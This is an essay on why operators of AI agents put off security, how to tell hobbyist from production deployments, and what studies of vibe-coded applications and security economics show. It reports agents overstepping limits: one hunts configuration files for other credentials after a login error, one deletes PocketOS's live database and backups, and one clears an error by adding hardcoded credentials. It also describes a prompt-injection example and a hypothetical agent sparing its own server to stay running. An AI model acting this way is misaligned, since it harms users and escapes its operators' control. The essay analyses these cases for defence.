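# Why security is put off when AI agents are deployed, and the practices that separate hobbyist from production use

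## What makes an agent deployment hobbyist or production

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input between them. An agent with access to a hotel account can cancel a booking, for example, where an ordinary chatbot would only explain how to do it. Programmers adopted agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic of traffic to its Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the activity. But agents have spread into other work, and in May 2026 six government cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on adopting them. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, described agents as a growing presence in mission-critical systems.

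An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it access and decides how to supervise it. Many operators get the agent working first and leave security for later. That may be sensible for someone sorting holiday photographs, but it probably isn't for a firm whose agent can access customer records. Software developers have long used "production" to mean the live system that real users depend on, but the distinction between hobbyist and production use of agents is harder to apply than it sounds.

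### How an agent gets its reach

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime, which is the program surrounding the model, combines the request with stored information about the user, such as their location, and descriptions of the available tools, here a weather service and a spreadsheet editor. It sends all of this to the model as text, and the model outputs a structured request to call the weather service. The runtime makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then outputs a request to write to the spreadsheet. The loop continues, with no person required at any step, until the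 model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

The tools are ordinary programs, and many of them need credentials, either an API key (a kind of password that one program presents to another) or the user's own login for mail or a calendar. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw and similar personal agents, which people run on their own machines, and found that the agents need local files, third-party plug-ins, a key for the language model and logins for the user's accounts. An operator can also install "skills", which are written instructions for further tasks and sometimes include programs.

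An agent's reach is everything it can read, change, spend or contact with the access it has. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls a similar concept "action-space" and distinguishes it from autonomy, the degree to which the agent decides its own steps. An agent can have high autonomy but little reach. For example, it may plan freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can touch, without harming anything outside. An agent that operates a browser has far wider reach, because it can do almost anything its user could do by clicking and typing.

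An agent's wrong action has usually taken effect before anyone reads about it, while a wrong answer has no effect until someone believes it. The person who gave the instruction may also have looked at very few of the steps. Across about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred (Anthropic, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, 2026). One error can also lead to others. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock.

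Most of what agents do is harmless. In the autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in the sample, though the estimate relies on Claude's judgment of each action.

### Four sources of dangerous actions

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a way to screen an agent's actions automatically, sorts dangerous actions by their cause.

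An overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would have allowed. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent ran into a login error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other credentials that might work, rather than asking for access.

In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about what its action will affect. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. But 614 folders in the test area were pointers to the original files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted about 48,000 originals in under two minutes.

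Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send the project's stored secrets to a web address "for validation". A person would find this odd, but an agent may comply because instructions and data both reach the model as text.

Finally, the model may pursue an aim of its own. For example, an agent told to cut a company's computing bill might spare the server it runs on because training has left it with a tendency to keep itself switched on. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it did not see this in practice, but that judgement applied to the models it had at the time, and later models need to be assessed separately.

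It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an agent made an honest mistake or was overeager. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the entire live database of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, along with all the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident record, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task, which sounds like an honest mistake. But according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when the trouble began, and it reached live storage using a credential with far too many permissions. That behaviour could as easily be called overeager. Either way, PocketOS's customers faced a 30-hour outage.

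All four can happen in any deployment. The same model with the same tools can misread a folder on a student's laptop or on a bank's server, but the two deployments differ in who the mistake would harm.

### Five tests

A hobbyist deployment is an agent that one person runs for their own purposes, with nobody else formally relying on it or answering for it. A production deployment is an agent that other people rely on, or that acts on live systems or data for which someone must answer. Five questions sort most cases:

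1. Who relies on the agent?
2. Who bears the loss when it goes wrong?
3. What data and systems does it touch?
4. Does anyone besides the operator have to answer for it?
5. Can anyone undo what it does?

*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) addresses a similar question about reliance on spreadsheets and scripts, most of which are written by people who are not professional programmers. It distinguishes programs by intent, that is, by whether they are mainly for their author's own use or for others. It also stresses that this is a continuum, since nobody can say what separates a program for five people from a program for fifty. This approach seems right for agents too.

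However, intent alone is not enough to classify an agent deployment. Errors in a household spreadsheet that stays on its owner's computer don't affect the accounts of the owner's employer, but an agent intended purely for personal use can delete the employer's files if it has access to them. The questions about loss and about data and systems are therefore needed to account for people who never agreed to depend on the agent. IMDA's list of risk factors is useful here: whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it connects to outside systems, and whether it can only read or also write. An agent that can only read a customer database cannot corrupt it, but it can still leak the data.

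Someone else must answer for the agent if they would have to account to a customer, a regulator or a court for any damage it causes. This may be an employer who has never heard of the agent.

Reversibility works a little differently from the other factors, because a permanent mistake doesn't by itself make a deployment production. The developer with the 614 pointers also lost the version history needed to rebuild the files, and this was still one person's loss on one person's project. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can move a meeting it has put in the wrong slot, with an agent that emails outsiders, which can't unsend an email. An operator who learns from a reversible mistake that other people's data was within reach has time to change the arrangement, whereas a permanent mistake does lasting harm before the operator has that warning.

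A deployment is production if other people rely on the agent, or if it acts on systems or data that someone is accountable for, however casual it feels. The other tests mostly help an operator notice that one of these conditions already holds. The two definitions do not cover a team that tries out an agent on invented data in a sandbox, since the team is neither one person pursuing a hobby nor a production operator. It belongs near the hobbyist end because nobody outside the experiment stands to lose anything.

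### Size, skill and payment

The simpler markers people often use, especially company size, are misleading. TechSpot calls PocketOS a startup, but being small did not protect its customers. A very large company, meanwhile, can run a throwaway experiment that touches nothing of value.

Skill does not reliably separate hobbyist from production deployments, because experienced users often supervise each step less. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people new to Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions of experience. Carelessness is a poor explanation, since the experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. Both styles of supervision can occur in hobbyist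 and production deployments.

Job title is also a poor predictor of who can build something that others come to depend on. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, 34% of the code-producing sessions by people in software occupations ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 29% for everyone else. The study measures expertise relative to the task, so an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. She may well build a tool that her whole department uses by the end of the month, without help from a professional programmer.

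Payment does not determine whether a deployment is hobbyist or production. Ko and colleagues pointed out that people write software for others for fun or as a public service as well as for money. An engineer who builds a demonstration on dummy data and then discards it does not have a production deployment, even if salaried, while a volunteer who runs a free agent for a few thousand strangers does have one.

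### Hard cases

A founder who works alone is running her agent in production if she has paying customers, because they rely on it and share in any loss. It can still feel like a hobby, since she writes the code, runs the agent and owns the company, and nobody else answers for it. PocketOS, whatever its headcount, shows how exposed such a business can be. TechSpot reports that the hosting service's interface allowed a single call to wipe a storage volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume. Jer Crane, who had been using the agent, blamed this setup more than the model. The company had to rebuild what it could by hand.

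An employee who runs a personal agent on a work laptop has a production deployment, even if the agent is intended for private use and nobody else relies on it. The laptop holds the employer's documents and probably a browser already logged in to the employer's systems. If the agent leaks a client list, the client will complain to the employer, who is responsible for the deployment but doesn't know it exists. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on any main device, work or personal, that holds sensitive data. Running the same agent on a separate machine with no work accounts or files would be hobbyist use.

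A company pilot with live credentials is harder to classify. "Pilot" implies that nothing depends on the agent yet, which may be true, but the credentials work just as well during a trial as after one. Anthropic's description of honest mistakes includes an agent treating a shared resource as if it belonged to a test, and at PocketOS a credential let the agent move from the test copy to the live one. A pilot is therefore production for as long as its credentials work, which can be long after everyone has stopped looking at an abandoned one. Using copied data makes a pilot safer only if the copy leaves out the sensitive data.

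An experienced developer may review work code line by line but let an agent run freely on prototypes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with one developer who approves every line an agent writes for shared systems and another who lets the agent "run wild" on demos. The same person could consistently do both, because "hobbyist" and "professional" describe deployments rather than people. Giving the agent free rein on a prototype seems safe because the code is disposable, but the agent's actions while writing it may have lasting effects. If the agent runs under the developer's usual account, with the usual keys, it can reach the company's live database even while writing a demo that nobody will ever use, which makes this case the same as that of the work laptop.

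### Changing category without a decision

Ko and colleagues noticed that a program written for private use may turn out to have wider value, and its untested code then needs more rigorous attention. In their account, the nature of the work changes when the author's intent does, for instance when a developer decides to share a private debugging tool with the team. An agent can move from hobbyist to production use without any such change of intent. Suppose someone sets one up to summarise their own inbox each morning. A colleague asks for a copy of the summary, and within a month the team plans its day around it. The owner then gives the agent write access to the shared calendar to save a step. Other people now rely on the agent and it changes a system that isn't the owner's, but nobody approved a production deployment.

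This may have happened on a large scale in early 2026. The longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew shorter after mid-January, and one of Anthropic's guesses was that people had come back from the holidays and moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. The number of users also doubled, which could explain the change by itself. If Anthropic's guess is right, many people started using a tool at work that they had learned on their own projects, and their old settings could easily have carried over. Anthropic reports that many users grant Claude Code blanket permissions for convenience. If a rule that lets an agent run any command on a hobby project applies to the whole machine, it also lets the agent run any command when the user works on the payroll system.

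## What it means to defer security, and how deferred work gets lost

Deferring security means leaving a known or expected piece of security work for later while the agent is already in use. Suppose an operator's settings for a hobby project now apply to her employer's payroll system. This is deferral if she had meant to narrow them before she brought the agent to work. It is not deferral if she doesn't know that the settings cover the whole machine, has decided that the convenience is worth the danger, or assumed that the agent's maker would block anything serious. The settings file looks identical in all four cases.

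The cases need different remedies. A warning about the settings would help an operator who didn't know how far they applied, but not one who already knows and has put off fixing them.

### Ignorance, risk acceptance and delegation

Ignorance means that the operator doesn't know the work is needed, so someone who connects an agent to their mailbox without having heard of prompt injection hasn't postponed a defence against it. Professionals can lack this knowledge too. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM, and nine said agents were too new for organisations to have established practices or expertise. One said there were "zero resources available".

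Risk acceptance is a decision never to do the security work. A hobbyist might give an agent unrestricted access to a spare laptop with no accounts on it, reasoning that the worst outcome is an afternoon spent reinstalling the system. No work has been deferred, so none can be forgotten. But the reasoning holds only while the laptop has no accounts on it. An operator who later logs in to a work account there has to decide again whether to accept the risk.

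Delegation means the operator assumes someone else has done the work. A shop owner may install a customer-service agent and assume the vendor has restricted it to looking up orders, when the key she gave it can also issue refunds. This is harmless if the vendor did take on the job, but everyone can easily assume that someone else has. Fifteen of the IBM developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or lay outside what they saw as their role. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a vulnerability that the team responsible for the tool did not prioritize.

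An operator who defers security still intends to do the work. Nine of the developers had put off safeguards under time pressure, especially when products or models changed faster than their teams could evaluate new protections. Another developer ranked one risk low because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with an AI assistant. By the paper's main count, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt (a later passage gives the number who left it out as 12), although some had just named the relevant weaknesses in the interview. They put security off until they reviewed the code, a delay of minutes or hours, and then only two of them caught problems that the task hadn't pointed out.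 The sample is tiny and nobody was going to use the code. One participant said he would not have accepted the same result in his real job.

A deferral can also turn into acceptance without anyone deciding that it should. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that teams under delivery pressure sometimes carried on despite recognising the risks. One participant said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code." It is hard to tell whether that participant had postponed the work or given up on it, and comments in the code may not help. Programmers mark unfinished work with a comment, usually beginning "TODO", but two engineers interviewed for *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022) said that a team that agrees not to fix something usually leaves a comment too. A newcomer who finds such a comment can't tell whether the team postponed the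 fix or decided against it.

### Deferral with a trigger and without one

Some deferred security work has a trigger, a date or event that makes it due. For example, an operator might plan to restrict the agent's database key before the first outside customer gets a login. If the operator only plans to restrict the key "later", the work never becomes overdue.

Code comments are probably the best available evidence of what happens to such promises, although most concern ordinary maintenance rather than security. In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) collected 6,540 comments from public code that mentioned AI tools and found 81 in which developers also admitted to unfinished or doubtful work. A typical one reads "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". About 21% of the 81 concerned missing tests or checks, compared with 2% in an earlier study of admitted shortcomings in code generally. The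 numbers are small, but they fit a pattern in which developers produce code quickly and put off checking it. Most of the quoted comments don't specify a date or event for completing the work.

*Wait For It*, by Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019), used the term "on-hold" for comments in which developers name the event they are waiting for. A follow-up by Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020), *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, found 133 of these comments in ten open-source projects, each tied to an entry in the project's list of known bugs and planned work. Developers had removed 93 of them, including 54 before the event happened and 30 after it. They removed about half of those 30 on the day of the event, so a trigger can work well. But 13% took more than a year, and 10 of the 40 comments still in the code named an event that had already happened. The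 study has no matched group of comments without triggers, so it can't show how much difference the trigger made. These were also established projects with public bug lists, which a person running an agent alone is unlikely to keep.

A deleted reminder is weak evidence that anyone did the work. In the 2019 study, Maipradit and colleagues checked 286 changes in which a developer had deleted a comment admitting a problem. In 58% of them, the developer had not fixed the problem, often because they had deleted the surrounding code along with the comment. Deleting both may be reasonable, but it can also remove the only record of work someone meant to do.

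Other deferred work is never written down. Three of the embedded-systems engineers said that people under heavy pressure put off even making a note of the postponed work, and one said that as a result "tomorrow has another thing that got forgotten".

A good trigger brings deferred work to someone able to do it. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes how a marketing department at the consultancy Thoughtworks asked its AI engineers to scale up a colleague's prototype for assembling videos. The AI tool recommended making a storage area public, which could have exposed unreleased brand material. An automated account also received a role that let it create access tokens for databases and other resources well beyond its task. The engineers caught both problems, and the finished platform went out to 150 users. If the prototype had instead spread from colleague to colleague,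 an engineer might never have reviewed it.

Software written by agents can hide that moment because it looks finished so early. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes building a code-analysis tool whose prototype seemed ready to demonstrate almost at once, but trouble started when the team tried to refine it. The paper still recommends this way of working for experiments and internal tools. An owner can see that a rough prototype needs more work, but may miss the same holes in a polished one.

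An operator who puts off repairing one unsafe routine may also have several to repair later. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents reproduce weaknesses similar to those already in the surrounding code. Outcomes differed by an average of 35.4% between secure and insecure surroundings when agents had to build on the existing code, and by 7.8% when the neighbouring programs served only as examples.

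### The audit of 200 vibe-coded applications

In "vibe coding", a person describes the software they want in plain language and a coding agent writes nearly all of it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for accepting AI-generated code with little inspection, but people now use it more broadly (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*). In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined vibe-coded applications on the public internet and traced how each flaw was introduced.

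They first searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a platform for building applications through conversation, and found 74,800 projects. Removing those that were very small, very large, thinly documented or not really applications left 38,078. They counted a project as vibe-coded only if AI had written the first version, at least 90% of later changes and at least 90% of the lines, which left 9,041 applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and a recorded development time of just over eight days.

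Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those were live at a public address. Deng and colleagues picked 200 of the 984 at random. They ran four automated audits on each, using two agents and two sets of security instructions, and got 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidate flaws. An agent then tested whether each one was exploitable, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed all the remaining candidates and confirmed 1,186, keeping only those that both judged an attacker could exploit.

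Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of these flaws, and the median vulnerable application had six. Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of the flaws critical or high in severity. One of the applications, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information.

The double review makes it unlikely that false alarms explain the 91%. The method also seems to have missed few flaws, since two outside researchers who audited 20 of the projects blind found nothing it had overlooked. But the study has no comparison group of sites that people built by hand at similar speed, so it can't show that agents made things worse. It also establishes only that strangers could reach the 200 applications, some of which may have had no users. By the definitions used so far, applications without users would be hobbyist deployments even with a public address, unless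 they held someone else's data.

### Unfinished work, demonstrations and quick fixes

For each flaw, two of the researchers read the code, its history and any nearby comments to work out how it had arisen. They identified eight failure modes, three of which resemble deferral.

The category closest to deferred security is the forgotten obligation, where the code marks a security task as temporary or incomplete and nobody returns to it before release. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a login route looks up a user by email address and lets them in. A comment says to add password verification once the database has a password field, and that "for now" the program will just log people in. The application went live like this, so anyone who knew a customer's email address could presumably log in as that customer. Forgotten obligations account for only 50 of the 1,186 flaws (4.2%), but 90%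 of them were rated critical or high, the highest share of any large group. This is consistent with people and agents tending to leave placeholders where a login or permission check belongs.

The login comment did have a trigger, which was the addition of the password field. But adding the field was also unfinished work that someone had to remember, so one deferred task depended on another. "Before the site goes public" would have been a better trigger, because someone has to deliberately put the site online.

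Demo-oriented design accounts for 174 flaws (14.7%), and 79% of these were critical or high. One application passed secret access tokens through a function named "encrypt" before storing them in the user's browser. The function only encoded them in base64, which anyone can reverse without a key, and a comment described this as being for a demo. Deng and colleagues treat such flaws as part of the intended design rather than as work left for later. That seems right for an application meant only as a demonstration, but all 200 applications had gone public. A shortcut justified as "for demo" is acceptable only until the demo becomes the product, even if nobody planned to replace it.

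In the third group, a person or an agent clears a visible error by weakening a security control. One application had trouble with its login service, so the agent added a second login route with the credentials written into the code. These "function-fix side effects" produced 100 flaws (8.4%), 77% of them critical or high severity. They are easier to lose track of than a TODO because the fix removes the error message that would have served as a reminder.

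The three groups together make up 324 flaws, or 27% of the total. Under a strict definition of deferral, only the 50 forgotten obligations would count, and even then it isn't obvious who deferred the work. In a vibe-coded project, the agent usually writes the TODO, and a user who never reads the code doesn't know it exists.

The largest group, which Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, contains 658 flaws (55.5%) in which the code broke a requirement that nobody had stated. One program took text from an outside service and wrote it into a web page without neutralising any code inside it, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Users don't think to ask for that protection, and the page works without it. A smaller share of these flaws, 58%, were of critical or high severity, but the group is so large that it still includes about 380 serious flaws, compared with 45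 among forgotten obligations. Better reminders would not prevent most of these flaws, because someone has to know a rule before they can be reminded of it.

### Replaying the mistakes

Deng and colleagues then tested whether different conditions would have prevented the flaws. They chose 70 flaws for which they could reconstruct both the project just before the flaw appeared and the task that led to it. These came from seven of the eight failure modes. They left out the eighth, in which the model invents technical facts, because those flaws are hard to reproduce.

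For each target, they asked an agent to build the same feature again and checked whether the same or a similar flaw came back. The baseline configuration used a mid-range model, GPT-5.6-Terra, with ordinary settings and a short request of the kind a non-expert might type. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. One used a weaker model, one used a stronger model, and one gave the agent additional security-hardening instructions. The other four changed the request, by making it longer and more technical, asking for well-structured code, asking the agent to review its changes, or asking for code that was "ready for production". None of the requests mentioned the flaw under test. They ran each of the eight configurations three times on each of the 70 targets, for a total of 1,680 runs.

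The flaw returned in 54 of 210 baseline runs, or 25.7%. Asking for code "ready for production" reduced this to 23 runs, a fall of 14.8 percentage points, and the security-hardening instructions reduced it by 13.8 points. The requests for well-structured code and for a review lowered the rate by only two or three points, and the stronger model did no better than the baseline. The detailed technical request raised the rate by 20 points, to 45.7%.

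The table shows how often flaws returned in the groups discussed above, alongside their frequency and severity in the audit.

| Failure mode | Flaws in the audit | Critical or high | Returned: baseline | Returned: "ready for production" | Returned: detailed technical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten obligations | 50 | 90% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 52.4% |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 | 79% | 31.0% | 11.9% | 54.8% |
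| Fixes that weaken a control | 100 | 77% | 48.1% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Hidden security rules | 658 | 58% | 24.2% | 6.1% | 36.4% |

The overall fall from 54 runs to 23 is unlikely to be luck, even though three attempts at one target are not independent evidence. The results in individual rows are much less certain. Forgotten obligations fell from six runs to three, across seven targets. The security-hardening instructions left that row at six, which may mean that a general checklist is poor at catching a specific unfinished task, but six runs are too few to tell. In 22% of the combinations of target and configuration, the three repeats disagreed despite identical conditions. No configuration eliminated every flaw.

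### What a stated purpose can do

The production request didn't mention passwords or escaping text on a web page, yet flaws of both kinds became rarer. The model must already have had much of the relevant knowledge but not used it when the request left out the code's purpose. Deng and colleagues suggest that the phrase makes robustness part of what counts as finishing the task. If so, an operator who doesn't state the purpose will often get code closer to a demonstration, whatever they intend to do with it.

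*SecDrift* (2026) found that naming an industry sector in the prompt did not reliably change how often code was vulnerable, although some of its prompts also altered the task, which makes the comparison less clear. Telling an agent that the code is for a bank may therefore have less effect on security than telling it that the code is going live.

The result for the detailed request conflicts with the usual expert advice to be specific. From the agents' working records, Deng and colleagues concluded that detailed technical instructions led the agent to follow the specification more literally and left less room for its own judgment about security. Detail about security, however, seems to help. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code build six web applications twice, once from a plain description and once from the same description plus a list of general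 security requirements that had been left unstated. The plain versions had 51 confirmed flaws, including all 13 rated critical or high, and the versions built with the list had 24. He ran each prompt only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the version built with the list had fewer flaws for all six applications. A brief hint may not be enough, since Andročec also cites earlier research in which short warnings about vulnerabilities barely changed the security of agents' code.

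Even with a stated purpose, an agent can recognise a danger and leave it in place. In 90 of the 434 replay runs where the flaw returned, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk in its record. It often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found the same habit, including one comment that the code was "HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Such a comment defers the work on the user's behalf. Little is lost if the user reads it and decides what to do, but a user who only looks at the running application becomes responsible for work they don't know about.

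### From code to the agent's own settings

All of this concerns software that agents build. Deng and colleagues did not study how operators configure the agents themselves, so the 91% figure does not measure how many agents run with excessive access. Adding "ready for production" to a request also does not reduce the permissions on a key the agent already holds.

Similar failures plausibly occur when operators configure agents. An operator may give an agent an administrator's key for a trial and leave it in place afterwards, much as fake encryption written for a demo can remain in the product. Or an agent may stop with a permission error, and the operator may widen its access until the error goes away. No study cited here measures how common either is.

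These deferrals are probably harder to find than those in code. The login route had a comment beside it and a history that researchers could read months later. An operator who clicks "always allow" to finish an afternoon's work may leave no sign that the setting was meant to be temporary.

Teams can also undo security work without postponing any. Those interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) put quality and correctness ahead of security and relied on system design for protection, for example by making an agent read-only. Read-only access guards against unwanted changes but not leaks, and 69% of the agents in the accompanying survey retrieved confidential data. If the team later lets the agent write to the database because users asked for it, the protection against unwanted changes disappears, and nobody will have written a TODO to replace it.

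## Why operators put security off, and whether the reasons hold

Some operators put security off through carelessness, but a careful one could also defend the choice. Suppose a freelance illustrator has set up an agent to file her invoices, and it logs in with a key that can do far more than filing. She knows this and means to replace the key. If a friend asked why she hadn't done so yet, her best answer would go roughly like this:

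1. There is little to lose.
2. She bears whatever loss there is.
3. The work will be cheaper, or better aimed, if she does it later.
4. If the danger grows, a warning will come in time for her to act.

She doesn't need all four claims. If a loss would be small and entirely her own, she can leave the key alone even if the work never gets easier and no warning comes. The claims about timing and warning matter once the loss could be large or fall on someone else, because she then has to explain what she gains by waiting and how she would know when to stop. If the loss will always be small, she has a reason never to replace the key, which is risk acceptance. A small loss is a reason to defer only if she expects the stakes to grow.

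Many organisations have ended up in her position. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The figure doesn't separate those who had considered the missing safeguards beforehand from those who noticed afterwards.

### There is little to lose

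Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their model starts from three quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the money the firm would lose in a breach.
- t is the probability that someone attempts one.
- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.

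They assume the firm can't change t, so they multiply t by λ and call the result L. The expected loss without further spending is then v × L. If the firm spends an amount z, the probability that an attempt succeeds falls from v to a lower value, written S(z, v). The expected net benefit of the spending is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The part in brackets is the fall in vulnerability. Multiplying it by L gives the money saved, and subtracting z takes off the cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves only one dollar. If even the first dollar would save less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

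That last case is the illustrator's first claim in mathematical form, and it applies more widely than one might expect. One family of curves in the paper is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how effectively spending reduces vulnerability. With β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, values Gordon and Loeb use in an illustration, the firm should spend nothing until its vulnerability passes 25%, when the expected loss is already $100,000. If a breach attempt were certain to succeed, the firm should spend $100,000 against an expected loss of $400,000.

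So spending nothing can be right even when the potential loss isn't small, because the decision depends on how much loss the next dollar prevents. Protection in this example is very expensive, since the firm must spend $100,000 to halve its vulnerability. Some protections for an agent take far less money or effort. The illustrator could probably swap her key for a narrower one in twenty minutes, and a modest expected loss is enough to justify that. Having little to lose is therefore a decent reason to put off an expensive control, but a poor reason to put off a quick change like hers.

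She could reply that the twenty minutes don't include the evening she would first spend learning what kinds of key exist. That is fair, and Gordon and Loeb's assumptions support it. They assume that the firm already has some security in place, so new spending carries no start-up cost, and they note that if the start-up cost were large enough, it would be best to spend nothing. A company with an IT department has usually done this groundwork already, but someone setting up her first agent hasn't.

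Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two broad families of curves, a firm should never spend more than about 37% (exactly 1/e) of its expected loss. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both taught, reported that tests had at least partly confirmed the model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes later proofs that extend the 37% ceiling to many more curves, but also counterexamples where the proofs' assumptions fail and the ceiling doesn't hold.

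In the second family of curves, protecting extremely vulnerable information can cost so much that the firm does better to leave it alone. With α and L as before, spending pays only when v is between roughly 10% and 70%. But the model holds L fixed, and an operator can reduce it, so this result doesn't justify spending nothing on prompt injection, even if an agent that reads the open web can always fall for a planted instruction. She may be unable to make the agent much harder to fool, but she can take away the access that would make a successful attack expensive.

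Two limits of the model matter more for agents than the exact percentage. First, Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because they assume a firm is indifferent between a gamble and its average outcome, which doesn't hold when the gamble could end the business. A company that keeps its live database and backups within reach of one key is therefore outside the model. Second, the operator has to know L, the loss a breach would cause. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues surveyed executives for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) and reported that all firms have trouble estimating future losses from breaches. Estimating L is even harder for an agent's operator, because it jumps whenever someone connects another tool. PocketOS, for example, would presumably have badly underestimated L for a routine task in its test system.

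### The operator bears the loss

The L in Gordon and Loeb's formula is the firm's own loss from a breach. Customers' losses count only to the extent that the firm ends up bearing them. Economists call a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision an externality.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that insecurity owes at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology. He compared fraud at cash machines in different countries. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.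 Liability seems to have affected both how much banks cared about security and how well they spent their money on it. Other differences between the countries could have contributed, but the result is consistent with Anderson's argument.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user may happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine, but is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft. An agent's operator can face the same choice. A sandbox that protects her files is worth money to her, whereas a limit on how many emails the agent can send to strangers mostly protects the strangers. Anderson later put the argument more briefly in *The Threat*, writing that things break when Alice guards a system and Bob pays for its failure.

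Whether a control is worth buying can depend on whose losses are counted, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a control costs $400 a year and cuts the yearly risk of an incident from 10% to 2%. If an incident would cost the operator $1,000, the control saves her an average of $80 a year and leaves her $320 worse off, so on her own account she is right to refuse it. Now suppose the same incident would also cost her customers $20,000 in total. The control then prevents an average of $1,680 a year in combined losses, which is $1,280 more than it costs, but the operator who pays for it is still $320 a year worse off.

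The control breaks even at a total loss of $5,000, so it becomes worth buying once other people stand to lose more than $4,000. But counting outsiders' losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of their expected loss, as Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) showed by extending the original model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. In the example, the customers' expected loss is 10% of $20,000, or $2,000 a year, which would justify at most about $740 of extra spending. That is enough for the $400 control but not for a $3,000 one.

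Cormac Herley's *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) offers the best defence of the illustrator. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ordinary users who ignore security advice are making a rational choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. He imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, so following advice against the attack has to take less than one second a day, or it wastes more time than the attack does.

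He found real advice that failed this test badly. By his estimate, phishing (fake messages and websites that steal passwords) caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average user lost about 2.2 minutes a year, while checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year. Counting the stolen money didn't change the comparison much, because banks generally repaid it.

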